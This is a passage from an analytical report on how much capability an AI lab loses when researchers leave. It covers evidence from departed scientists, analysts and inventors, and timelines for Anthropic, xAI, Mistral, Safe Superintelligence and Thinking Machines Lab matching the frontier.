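These lags don't directly measure how long secrets last. Makers of open-weight models often have less compute and worse data, so they may learn a method long before they can match its results. They also use distillation, which can let them match an ability without learning how the leader produced it. Some also tune their models to do well on public tests. A lag of four to seven months is probably a reasonable guide to when a rival can offer similar results, but a poor guide to when it learns the leader's methods.

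Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, a team whose methods were four months out of date would need roughly 1.4 times as much compute to get the same result, which a well-funded team could afford. But that figure is an average. A few ideas save much more compute than others, and Epoch AI notes that some, like the transformer, save more as training runs get bigger.

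Fast copying is compatible with what Collins found, because the companies that matched o1 within months already had people who had trained large models and could act on a hint. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that a stolen recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it. This is encouraging for a team of defectors, since their skill stays useful longer than the secrets that the law may forbid them to use.

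### What a lab can do to keep knowledge

Companies can guard against this loss by writing more down. Ankura, a consulting firm, recommends keeping a log of what a company tried and rejected. The log helps new staff and turns vague experience into an identifiable secret that the company can defend in court. This is useful because courts have disagreed about secrets that people carry in their memories, as Terms.Law's *Noncompetes, NDAs And AI-Enhanced Job Hopping* (2025) explains. Ankura finds that most companies resist the extra work. Even diligent staff can record only what they know is important, and the laser builders often didn't know which details mattered.

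Shared code preserves more, because it keeps running after its author leaves. If everyone trains models with the same tested programs, a new engineer inherits many old decisions without having to understand them. That becomes a problem when something has to change. The weapons laboratories had programs of up to a million lines and still needed experienced designers to judge when to believe the results. Sharing code widely also lets more people take a good idea to a competitor.

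A lab can limit that risk by restricting access, so that few people know a complete method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this the central principle of their security advice. AI companies already restrict some access, but Buck and Anders estimate that a technical employee still learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't. Strict separation would slow research, and at the highest security levels it would limit travel, remote work and conversation between colleagues. It also leaves the lab more exposed to a walkout. If only five people understand how a model's training data was mixed, a rival will find it harder to learn the method, but the lab could lose it when those five leave together.

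A lab that keeps a departing researcher on its payroll for a six-month notice period, away from both its secrets and its competitors, can expect much of what they know to become outdated. This would have worked less well against someone who knew about o1 in late 2023, because OpenAI didn't announce the model until September 2024. Notice periods also do little about skills, which last longer than six months. American staff can usually resign without notice unless their contract requires it, and a lab in California can't enforce a noncompete clause after they leave.

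The lab could instead use the notice period to train a successor. That works best if the successor has already been doing part of the job, as the younger weapons designers had. A lab can prepare for ordinary departures by making sure that at least two people have run each important process, and by rotating staff between teams. This takes up good researchers' time with work that someone else already does well. It protects against a walkout only if the second person stays, and colleagues who work closely together may well leave together.

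## What happened when other fields lost their scientists and teams?

Comparing labs that lost staff with labs that kept theirs can mislead, because good researchers often leave a lab that is already in trouble. Economists avoid this problem by studying natural experiments, in which the loss had nothing to do with how the research was going, such as a sudden death. The best ones come from science and engineering, where papers and patents publicly record what people produced before and after. Studies of stock analysts and law firms are less able to separate the effects of a departure from its causes, but they cover people who chose to leave, as the staff of an AI lab would.

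### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities. Some science departments lost many of their best people and others lost nobody. During the Second World War, bombing destroyed some departments' buildings but not others'. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how the two kinds of loss affected the departments' research. A walkout raises a similar question because it also separates people from equipment.

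When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that loss faded. If the output of 100 departments followed a bell curve, the department ranked 50th would drop to about 58th after losing a tenth of its scientists, but only to 52nd after losing a tenth of its buildings and equipment.

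If the damage kept growing in proportion to the share of scientists lost, the same department would fall to about 84th after losing half of them. This is a guess, because most departments in the data lost a far smaller share. The department might do better than that if it closed its weakest projects, or much worse if nobody were left to teach the newcomers.

Waldinger found that losing star scientists did much more damage than losing others, because stars attract other successful scientists. This helps explain why the departments didn't recover. A university could rebuild a laboratory with money, but a department without its stars had trouble hiring people as good as those it had lost. Its weaker recruits would have made the next round of hiring harder.

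In earlier work on the same dismissals, Waldinger found that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a remaining scientist's publication record by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, according to the summary in *Team-specific capital and innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018). But he found no wider effect on colleagues at the same university who had not written papers with the person who left. So most of a department's decline probably came from losing the dismissed scientists' work and from weaker successors, rather than from the remaining staff getting worse at their jobs.

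This is the best evidence that people matter more than physical capital in research, but it comes from a period when research was cheap. A mathematician of the 1930s needed a library and a desk. Much of today's research depends on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators, so losing a tenth of the equipment could do more harm now than it did then.

Ukraine is a modern case, but a harder one to interpret. *War and Science in Ukraine*, by Ganguli and Waldinger, reports that the country's scientists published about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion. About 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, 22% of the top universities had suffered physical destruction, and joint work with Russian scientists fell by more than 40%. Because all of this happened at once, we can't tell from these figures how much of the decline came from losing people.

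### Losing one collaborator

Sudden deaths allow a closer study of the effect on the people left behind. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, identified 112 leading American life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003 while still doing research. They followed 5,267 of the stars' co-authors at US medical schools and compared them with similar scientists whose star co-author had not died. They gave more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

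The co-authors' output fell by about 8%, or about 5% not counting papers written with the star, and showed no sign of recovering. The decline became statistically clear only after three or four years, perhaps because the co-authors were still working through the star's last ideas and spending grants they had already won.

Each star had 47 such co-authors on average, so a 5–8% fall in their output was equivalent to two to four of them stopping work, on top of the star's own missing papers. Very little of this loss fell on the star's employer. Only about 12% of the co-authors, or roughly six per star, worked at the same institution, and their output fell no more than the others'. However, the study left out graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the people in a university who most resemble an AI lab's junior staff.

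Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors mainly lost a source of ideas. Output fell by about 12% among those whose research topics were closest to the star's, whereas the star's connections to funding panels made no clear difference. Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) describes a later paper, by Azoulay and two others, on the rest of the field after a star's death. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8% more in the field on average, and an unusually large share of the new papers became highly cited. Many of their authors were new to the field. The death of a dominant figure can therefore make room for new ideas, but in this case the benefit went to outsiders, who could work at any institution.

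Jaravel and colleagues studied ordinary inventors rather than stars. They used US tax and patent records to find 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger, and compared 14,150 of their surviving co-inventors with 13,350 people whose co-inventors had similar careers but lived. Eight years after the death, the bereaved co-inventors' patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, were 15% below what they would otherwise have been. Their earnings were 4% lower, or about $7,000 a year.

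Most of the damage came from inventions the pair could no longer make together, and it was worse for people who had collaborated intensively. The evidence also suggests that partners become more valuable to each other as they complete more projects. If so, a company can't fully replace a lost team member with someone equally talented who gets on with the others, because the new team still has to build up shared experience.

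The findings of the two studies differ on how much close collaboration matters. Azoulay and colleagues found that frequent co-authors of a star lost only slightly more than occasional ones, and the difference could be due to chance. The findings may differ because many people can use a star's ideas without working beside the star, whereas two inventors' knowledge of each other's habits is useful only to them. Frontier labs depend on both leading thinkers and practised teams.

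One death also leaves the rest of the organisation intact. Jaravel and colleagues looked at coworkers who had never invented anything with the deceased, and ruled out disruption to the company as an explanation for their results. A company can apparently absorb the loss of one inventor, but this is little evidence of what happens when it loses hundreds, because the people who would normally cover for a missing colleague have gone as well.

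### Moving alone or with colleagues

People who change jobs, unlike those who die, can use their knowledge again. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) examines how well this works for stock analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy. The sample was 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Analysts counted as stars once they had appeared in a magazine's annual rankings, which professional investors decided by vote.

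When analysts moved to another bank, their performance fell by about 20% on average and had not fully recovered five years later. Yet 85% of the people the researchers interviewed on Wall Street believed an analyst's performance did not depend on the employer. One star who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour.

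The averages hide large differences between kinds of move. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) separates moves by the strength of the new employer and by whether the analyst brought teammates. *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* (Groysberg and Lee, 2009) looks at what the new employer wanted the analyst to do.

| Kind of move | Change in the analyst's performance | Source |
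|---|---|---|
| Alone | Among the sharpest declines | *Can They Take It With Them?* |
| To a weaker bank | Among the sharpest declines | *Can They Take It With Them?* |
| To an equally strong bank | Declined for two years | *Can They Take It With Them?* |
| To a stronger bank | No significant decline | *Can They Take It With Them?* |
| With teammates | No significant decline | *Can They Take It With Them?* |
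| To strengthen an existing activity | Short-term decline only | Groysberg and Lee |
| To start a new activity | Short- and long-term decline, partly avoided by bringing colleagues | Groysberg and Lee |

These results are weaker evidence than the deaths and dismissals because the analysts chose to move. People often change jobs at their peak, so some would have fallen in the rankings anyway. Those who could bring a team may also have been stronger already. Investors' votes partly reflect the bank's sales staff and reputation, which an analyst can't take along. Researchers also rely on their lab's colleagues and tools, but they aren't ranked by investors' votes.

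Still, evidence from inventors supports the same conclusion about teams. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers went bankrupt, which is about the closest this research gets to the breakup of a whole organisation. After the bankruptcy, inventors who had depended on a team produced fewer patents, with less impact. Inventors who had worked together often moved to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. Jaravel and colleagues also found that some teams kept working together after a change of employer. Among patents that members of a 2002 team applied for between 1997 and 2007, about 30% included at least one other member of that team, and the share was still about 22% where the patent belonged to a different owner.

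Even a large team that keeps its skills may struggle if its new employer lacks what the old one provided. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its share-trading business took 70 professionals to County NatWest Securities, the American arm of a British bank that was trying to grow. Most of the stars left in less than two years because they couldn't rebuild what they had at Drexel, and their leader resigned in December 1992. Another British-owned bank, BZW, hired 40 of Drexel's analysts and salespeople. Less than a year later, the head of its share business was out of a job because of the losses. Groysberg and colleagues chose these cases to warn companies against hiring stars, so the cases don't show how often such moves fail.

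A study of 2,086 mutual fund managers in the 1990s, cited by Groysberg and colleagues, attributed 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the institution. The institution's share includes all the manager's colleagues. In a walkout from an AI lab, many colleagues would leave together, so the lab can't be assumed to keep 70% of its capability.

### When leavers start a rival

Unlike these studies, *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips, 2002) measures what happens to an employer when its own people set up in competition. Phillips used records of Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996 and treated a firm as a parent if one of its members left to found another. The founders took resources and working routines with them, and this transfer reduced the parent's chances of survival and improved the new firm's.

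Lawyers who leave can damage their old firm quickly, since clients often follow them and the firm owns little else of value. An AI lab is less exposed because it keeps its model. It is also hard to tell how much departures contribute to a law firm's failure, because lawyers may leave when they see that the firm is already doing badly. The natural experiments with deaths avoid this problem, but they leave out the damage a new competitor can do.

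### Where AI labs differ

An AI lab spends far more on equipment than a 1930s science department did, and Anthropic spends much more on computing than on staff. Waldinger's figures therefore probably overstate how well a team could do without its old lab's resources. They also compare equal percentages of people and physical capital, not equal sums of money, so they don't imply that a lab should give up chips to keep researchers. The analysts are a closer comparison. They did worst when they moved to banks with fewer resources, and most new labs start with much less compute than the company their founders left.

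But the German departments recovered from losing buildings, and compute is easier to replace than a bombed laboratory if a team has enough money and someone has chips to rent. A lack of compute might therefore only delay a well-funded team.

A leading AI model can fall behind within a year, so losses that last for decades matter less in AI than in other fields, and delays of a year or two matter much more. Star analysts who moved between equally strong banks needed two years to recover. At the recent pace, the best AI models would gain about 28 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time. A rival lab that hires a few researchers can rely on its existing staff while they settle in, but at an entirely new lab everyone is settling in at once.

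Fast research should also make the damage to the old lab show up sooner. Jaravel and colleagues found that the decline after losing a co-inventor was gradual mainly in technologies where inventions take a long time. Where inventing was faster, the decline came sooner but still lasted. At an AI lab, unreleased models might hide the damage for one release, but probably not for two.

There are also far fewer frontier labs than there were investment banks. An analyst at one of the 78 banks could often find another much like it, and 57% of the moves in the sample were between banks of similar strength. An AI researcher who wants comparable resources can choose from only a handful of labs, all direct competitors. When a researcher moves to one of them, a close rival gains the skills the old lab loses, whereas nobody gains the skills of a scientist who dies. Replacements are also hard to find, because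 most people who have trained a frontier model already work for one of these few labs.

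## How long did Anthropic's founders need to rebuild what they had at OpenAI?

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a team leaving a frontier lab and starting again. Its founders had led the work on GPT-3, the language model that put OpenAI ahead in 2020. They left as a group but had to start without a model, computers or customers. Within about a year they had a language model roughly comparable to GPT-3. They needed just over three years to match GPT-4, OpenAI's next major advance.

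### Who left, and what they had done

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. He had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and had set the company's research direction with Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion thread, lists departures spread across December, January and February, based on social media posts and LinkedIn profiles.

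Sources differ on how many people left OpenAI for Anthropic. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counts the two Amodeis and at least nine others. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reports about 12 others, and Contrary Research says 14 people eventually followed Dario Amodei. OpenAI had about 120 employees in early 2020, so roughly a tenth of the company left.

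The tenth who left were unusually important. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists what each of its 31 authors did. Eight of them were at Anthropic by the end of 2021. Dario Amodei had designed and led the research. Three of the four people who ran the pre-training experiments (Amodei, Tom Brown and Ben Mann) went to Anthropic. Mann had also collected and cleaned the training data with a colleague who stayed. Jack Clark had led the analysis of the model's social effects, and Amanda Askell had helped run the tests in which people judged its writing. Daniela Amodei, who was not an author, had run safety and policy at OpenAI.

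Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, and had helped decide how large to make it. They based the prediction on an earlier study with colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which found that a model's error falls smoothly as its size, training data and training compute increase. Doubling the number of weights, for example, cut the error by about 5%. A lab that trusted these results could commit to a much bigger training run before anyone had shown it would work. Five of the study's ten authors went to Anthropic.

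The team also lacked Scott Gray, who had written fast low-level programs for OpenAI's chips, and the six engineers who had tuned its computing clusters for the largest models. Like the British scientists who came home from Los Alamos, the founders had done only some of the necessary jobs themselves.

### What they had to replace

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights, which it had licensed to Microsoft, and the code used to train them. It also kept its cleaned datasets, its first paying customers and access to a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for it with 10,000 Nvidia chips.

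The team could replace much of this with public material. Brown, Mann and colleagues had published GPT-3's training settings, including how fast to adjust the weights and how much text to process at each step. They had also explained how they cleaned Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. They trained a small program to score each page by how closely it resembled a better collection of text, used the scores to decide which pages to keep, and removed near-duplicates.

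Anthropic described its first large models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021). The researchers wrote that they had trained the models in a way "substantially similar" to GPT-3. About 55% of the training data was filtered Common Crawl and 32% was books from the internet. Most of the smaller sources came from The Pile, a public dataset, and about a tenth of all the data was computer code.

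McCandlish led the pre-training, often working with Kaplan. The two had planned GPT-3's scale at OpenAI and now ran the equivalent work themselves. At least ten of the paper's 22 authors had come from OpenAI, so the founders had recruited and trained up to a dozen newcomers in the same year they wrote their code.

### From incorporation to Claude 3

Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round in May 2021 and said it would focus on research for the time being. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round seven months before FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he headed, collapsed. That round made up more than four-fifths of the money Anthropic had announced by then.

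Most model dates in the table below come from Thompson's *Timeline from OpenAI to Anthropic to Claude-Next* (2023). The staff figure for summer 2022 comes from Singh's *Anthropic: The $1.5 Trillion Company That Let ChatGPT Go First* (2026). The 2023 funding figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Research* (2023), a notice by Orrick, a law firm that advised on the deal.

| Date | Months since incorporation | Event | Staff | Money or compute |
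|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 0 | Incorporation | 7 co-founders | None yet |
| May 2021 | 4 | First funding round | 11–15 from OpenAI | $124 million |
| December 2021 | 11 | Paper on models with up to 52 billion weights | 22 authors | 1.2 × 10²³ operations for the largest |
| April 2022 | 15 | Second funding round | About 40 | $580 million |
| August 2022 | 19 | First internal version of Claude finishes training | About 50 | Not public |
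| March 2023 | 26 | Claude released to a limited set of customers | Not public | Not public |
| April 2023 | 27 | Pitch to investors for a much larger model | Not public | About 10²⁵ operations planned |
| May 2023 | 28 | Third funding round | Not public | $450 million |
| March 2024 | 38 | Claude 3 released | 300 or more | Not public |

Contrary Research gives a doubtful date, April 2022, for the start of a closed test of Claude with outside partners. According to Thompson, the first version of Claude finished training four months later. They may be referring to different models, since Anthropic had been turning its language models into assistants since 2021.

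### Was the 2021 model as good as GPT-3?

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a training run takes about 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens in arithmetic operations. For each token, the model multiplies by each weight once and adds the result, which is two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

| | GPT-3 | Anthropic's largest 2021 model |
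|---|---|---|
| Weights | 175 billion | 52 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 400 billion |
| Tokens per weight | 1.7 | 7.7 |
| 6 × weights × tokens | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.25 × 10²³ |
| Figure in the developers' paper | 3.14 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Longest text it could handle at once | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens |

Anthropic's model therefore took about 40% as much computing to train as GPT-3. The rule leaves out some of the computing used to relate each token to earlier ones, and this part grows with the length of the text. Including it would raise the share to roughly 42%, because Anthropic trained on longer passages.

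A model trained with 40% as much compute as another may perform just as well, because performance also depends on how a lab splits its compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most extra compute should go into size. Their equation predicts that Anthropic's model's errors would be about 5% larger than GPT-3's, roughly the increase from halving the number of weights.

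DeepMind's later Chinchilla study gave data more credit. Its equation for the error of a model with N weights and D tokens is:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The equation gives 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00 for GPT-3 and 1.69 + 0.09 + 0.23 = 2.01 for Anthropic's model. The first number in each sum is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The totals are almost equal because OpenAI had made GPT-3 very large for the amount of text it learned from. The Chinchilla result has held up better, so its smaller estimate of the gap is more believable. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the two studies also counted weights differently, but for models this large the difference is 1% or less.

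Neither equation accounts for the quality of the data. Anthropic's model was trained on a good deal of code and could process longer documents, while GPT-3 could probably recall more facts because it was larger. Published test scores aren't a reliable way to compare the models either. Askell and colleagues found that spacing and punctuation alone made a very large difference to scores on one standard test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Two labs that format the same test differently can therefore get quite different scores from equally good models.

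Anthropic probably matched GPT-3 about 11 months after incorporating, or a year after Amodei left OpenAI. The training run must have finished before the paper came out, so the actual time would be a little shorter. If the 2021 model was slightly worse than GPT-3, the first internal Claude almost certainly was not, which puts the upper limit at 19 months.

Both figures are based on the assumption that GPT-3 was OpenAI's best model when the team left. It was seven months old by then, and OpenAI may have had a better one in house. OpenAI was also ahead in areas where the founders didn't try to rebuild its work. A week after announcing Amodei's departure, it introduced DALL·E, a program that made pictures from written descriptions.

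### Catching up with GPT-4

Anthropic seemed close to the frontier in the summer of 2022, when it had a working assistant and OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. According to NDTV, Amodei has since said that Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful these models were before the public could.

But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the same month that Anthropic finished training the first Claude, according to Thompson. The public first saw both models on 14 March 2023, and GPT-4 was clearly stronger. Anyone comparing released products in late 2022 would have thought Anthropic was nearly level with OpenAI, when it was about to fall a generation behind.

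Anthropic caught up with OpenAI on 4 March 2024, when it released Claude 3. The largest version, Opus, beat GPT-4 in Anthropic's tests of mathematics, reasoning, questions about documents and science diagrams. Those tests used GPT-4's original scores, although OpenAI had since improved the model. Later that month, Opus also narrowly took first place from the newer GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In June, Claude 3.5 Sonnet set records in graduate-level science questions and programming.

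Anthropic therefore took about 38 months from incorporation to catch up, or 41 on the stricter standard. It released Claude 3 almost exactly a year after OpenAI released GPT-4, and 19 months after OpenAI finished training GPT-4.

We can also use these figures to estimate how fast Anthropic improved after matching GPT-3. If it took 11 months to match GPT-3 and 38 to catch up with the frontier, its models must have improved about 1.4 times as fast as the frontier in between. If matching took 19 months, they must have improved twice as fast. Progress was not this steady, but either way Anthropic had to improve faster than OpenAI for about two years.

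That took far more money than the first stage. Anthropic's largest run would have needed about 280,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip in 2021, or 12 days on 1,000 chips. At roughly $4 per chip-hour, a typical cloud price then, the run would have cost a little over $1 million, less than 1% of the first funding round. Trial runs and mistakes would have cost several times more, but a startup could still afford them.

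Anthropic needed much more money to build a GPT-4-sized model. In its April 2023 pitch, as Thompson quotes it, the company planned a training run of about 10²⁵ operations, some 80 times its 2021 run. It expected to spend a billion dollars over 18 months, more than it had raised in its first two funding rounds combined. That autumn, a few months before Claude 3 was released, Amazon and Google promised it a combined total of up to $6 billion. The founders' skill probably explains much of why the two companies were willing to invest, but Anthropic would not have produced Claude 3 without the money.

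### How much did the founders' experience matter?

Other groups also reached GPT-3's level at about this time. In August 2021 AI21 Labs, an Israeli company whose founders had not come from OpenAI, released a language model with 178 billion weights that performed about as well as GPT-3. DeepMind described an even larger model in December. Both organisations had existed for years and, unlike Anthropic, did not have to hire a staff from nothing. Still, they show that a capable team could match GPT-3 within about 15 months of reading the paper. The founders' experience may have saved Anthropic some months and a lot of failed runs, but it wasn't necessary for reaching that level.

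Experience probably mattered more after GPT-3, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, data or training method, and no team could work from a paper as Anthropic had with GPT-3. AI21 matched GPT-3 sooner than Anthropic but did not go on to match GPT-4 at the frontier. Anthropic's better access to money is one obvious reason for the difference, but its effect cannot be cleanly separated from that of the founders' judgement about what to build.

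The lack of competition helped too. Google had strong language models but kept them mostly private, and few investors were paying for GPT-3-sized training runs before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic had no customers to lose in 2021, and almost nobody else was selling such models, so it could spend the year recruiting and writing code. A team leaving a lab after 2023 would have faced much more competition for the best chips and engineers.

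Anthropic also slowed itself down. Singh describes staff arguing on Slack in the summer of 2022 about whether to release Claude, with some fearing that its success would make other labs rush out their own chatbots. Amodei held Claude back. He has said the delay probably gave the world a few more months and lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. The dates support this account, though it flatters the company. Claude came out seven months after its first version finished training, and Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo were testing it for part of that time.

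It is harder to say how much this slowed the model-building. Anthropic says it concentrated on research for its first year and a half and committed fully to selling products only in September 2022. An earlier launch might have brought in revenue and large investors sooner, but OpenAI already had GPT-4. Even if the delay set Claude 3 back by the full seven months, Anthropic would have needed about two and a half years to catch up without the delay.

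## How close to the frontier have later spinout labs come?

Anthropic's rise showed investors that a team from a frontier lab could build a serious competitor, and many researchers have raised money on that promise since 2023. Few have got as far as Anthropic. xAI led public tests within about two years of its founding. Mistral came within a year or so of the best models and then fell further behind. Thinking Machines Lab released its first model in July 2026 and said that stronger ones existed, while Safe Superintelligence has released nothing. Some of these labs never tried to build what their founders' old employers were building, so their results are an imperfect guide to which teams are strongest.

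### xAI and Mistral

Elon Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023. Most of his 11 co-founders came from Google and DeepMind, and the others from OpenAI, Microsoft, Tesla and the University of Toronto. Unlike Anthropic's founders, they were not an existing team.

xAI released its first model, Grok-1, eight months after the company was founded. It scored 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had scored 70%, and GPT-4 had scored 86%. That put xAI roughly a year behind OpenAI's released models.

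xAI then bought an enormous amount of computing. It raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. In Memphis it assembled 100,000 H100 chips in 122 days, by Musk's account, and doubled the number about three months later. Grok 2 reached GPT-4's level in August 2024. Grok 3, which used about ten times as much training compute as Grok 2, took first place in Chatbot Arena in February 2025, 23 months after incorporation.

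By a stricter standard, xAI caught up in July 2025. When Grok 3 came out, OpenAI had already shown results from o3, a stronger model it had not yet released. In July, Grok 4 took the lead on an index of many tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, and held it for about a month, until OpenAI released GPT-5.

Mistral started in Paris a month after xAI. Arthur Mensch had worked on the Chinchilla study at DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had helped build Meta's first Llama model. They raised €105 million within two months. In September 2023 they released Mistral 7B, which beat a Llama 2 model almost twice its size on every test they reported. Mistral Large followed in February 2024 and scored 81% on MMLU, a little below GPT-4, which was then 11 months old. Mistral Large 2, released that July, roughly matched the original GPT-4.

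Mistral took 15 months, and xAI 17, to match the frontier as it had stood when each started. After that they diverged. By the end of 2024, Mistral had raised about €1.1 billion and xAI about $12 billion. Mistral trained its December 2025 flagship model on 3,000 chips, while xAI had had 200,000 for most of that year. The Mistral model competed with the best open-weight models that answer without a long chain of reasoning, but it was well short of the frontier.

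This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison among the spinouts, since both labs started at almost the same time with experienced people. It suggests that a good team can match a past frontier with fairly little compute but needs far more to catch up with the current one as it advances. The comparison isn't clean, because Mistral also chose to make small, cheap models that European companies could run on their own machines, and it might have done so even with more money.

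If xAI matched the starting frontier after 17 months and caught up after 23, the catch-up formula implies that its models improved nearly four times as fast as the frontier in between. If it caught up in July 2025 instead, the figure is about two and a half times, and it is lower still if xAI had matched GPT-4 some months before it released Grok 2. Anthropic's equivalent figure was 1.4 to 2. xAI had advantages besides its chips, because by 2024 there were many more published methods to copy and many more people who had trained large models.

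### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 after nearly a decade there. He had started the research that led to o1. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, an investor who had run AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. The company's only aim was to build a safe AI system smarter than humans. The founders promised to avoid distraction by "management overhead or product cycles", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*.

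Investors have given SSI billions of dollars on those terms. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, lists three rounds: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. SSI has only about 50 employees, in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. Sutskever refused, but Meta hired Gross, its chief executive. In a message published in SSI's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever told staff and investors that Gross had left on 29 June and that he was replacing Gross as chief executive. The technical team had always reported to Sutskever, so SSI lost a business leader but probably little research ability.

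By mid-November 2026, SSI had gone 29 months without releasing a model, product, paper or demonstration, according to FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026). There had only been rumours of a release. In August, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that SSI would launch a model that month, but it did not. After Baker's comment, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which backs SSI, wrote that he had access to an unnamed model that would be the year's most important release. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation that the model could keep learning after training by updating its own weights as it read.

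In a November 2025 interview, summarised in 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), Sutskever explained why he is not building another chatbot. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when labs improved their models mainly by making them bigger. He thinks scaling still helps but will not bring another leap of the same size, because today's models generalise far worse than people do. If he is right, a small group with a better idea could overtake labs with far more chips. Since the interview, labs have continued to make large gains with methods descended from the ones he considers limited, which counts somewhat against him but doesn't rule out a better method.

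SSI has also found that it needs more chips to pursue its idea. In July 2025, Sutskever wrote, "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do." A year later, NVIDIA (2026) announced that its investment and its new Vera Rubin systems would increase SSI's compute about tenfold, and Sutskever said the company had research "worthy of scaling up". Until then, SSI had relied mainly on Google's AI chips, according to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026).

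Nvidia invested in SSI after seeing some of its secret research, which is better evidence of progress than Sutskever's reputation. But Globes expects SSI to spend much of the investment on Nvidia's chips. Because that money would return to Nvidia as sales, Nvidia may have been less demanding about the science.

FutureSearch rates SSI the most credible challenger among the new labs, but doesn't expect it to have a frontier-class model until about April 2031, nearly seven years after its founding. It puts the chance that SSI shows the public nothing before the end of 2028 at 42%. Its median estimate of SSI's computing capacity in 2028 is 0.29 gigawatts, measured by the power the chips draw. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and used roughly half of it for research. SSI has no customers, so it could put all its capacity into research, which would give it nearly a third of what OpenAI's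 researchers had three years earlier. Newer chips do more work per watt, which would narrow that gap. These are guesses about a company that tells outsiders almost nothing, and FutureSearch admits that it struggled to forecast SSI.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab is a better test of what people can take from OpenAI, because much of its team had worked there. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024, launched the lab in February 2025. Two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and John Schulman, had both led post-training at OpenAI. In July 2025 the lab raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, then the largest first funding round in Silicon Valley's history.

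Thinking Machines Lab released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Tinker lets developers fine-tune other companies' open-weight models without managing the chips themselves. It suited a lab that had experts in post-training but no model of its own.

The departures began that autumn, when Meta hired the co-founder Andrew Tulloch. On 14 January 2026, OpenAI announced that Zoph and Luke Metz, both co-founders, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team, were returning. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, relay conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati reportedly told staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, wrote that he had told Murati two days earlier that he was thinking of leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. A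 day later, two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reported to be leaving, Guy for OpenAI.

Lilian Weng left in late July, saying that being a co-founder was harming her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Within days, according to Axios, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on using AI to improve later AI systems. Four co-founders had left in less than a year, three of them apparently to return to OpenAI.

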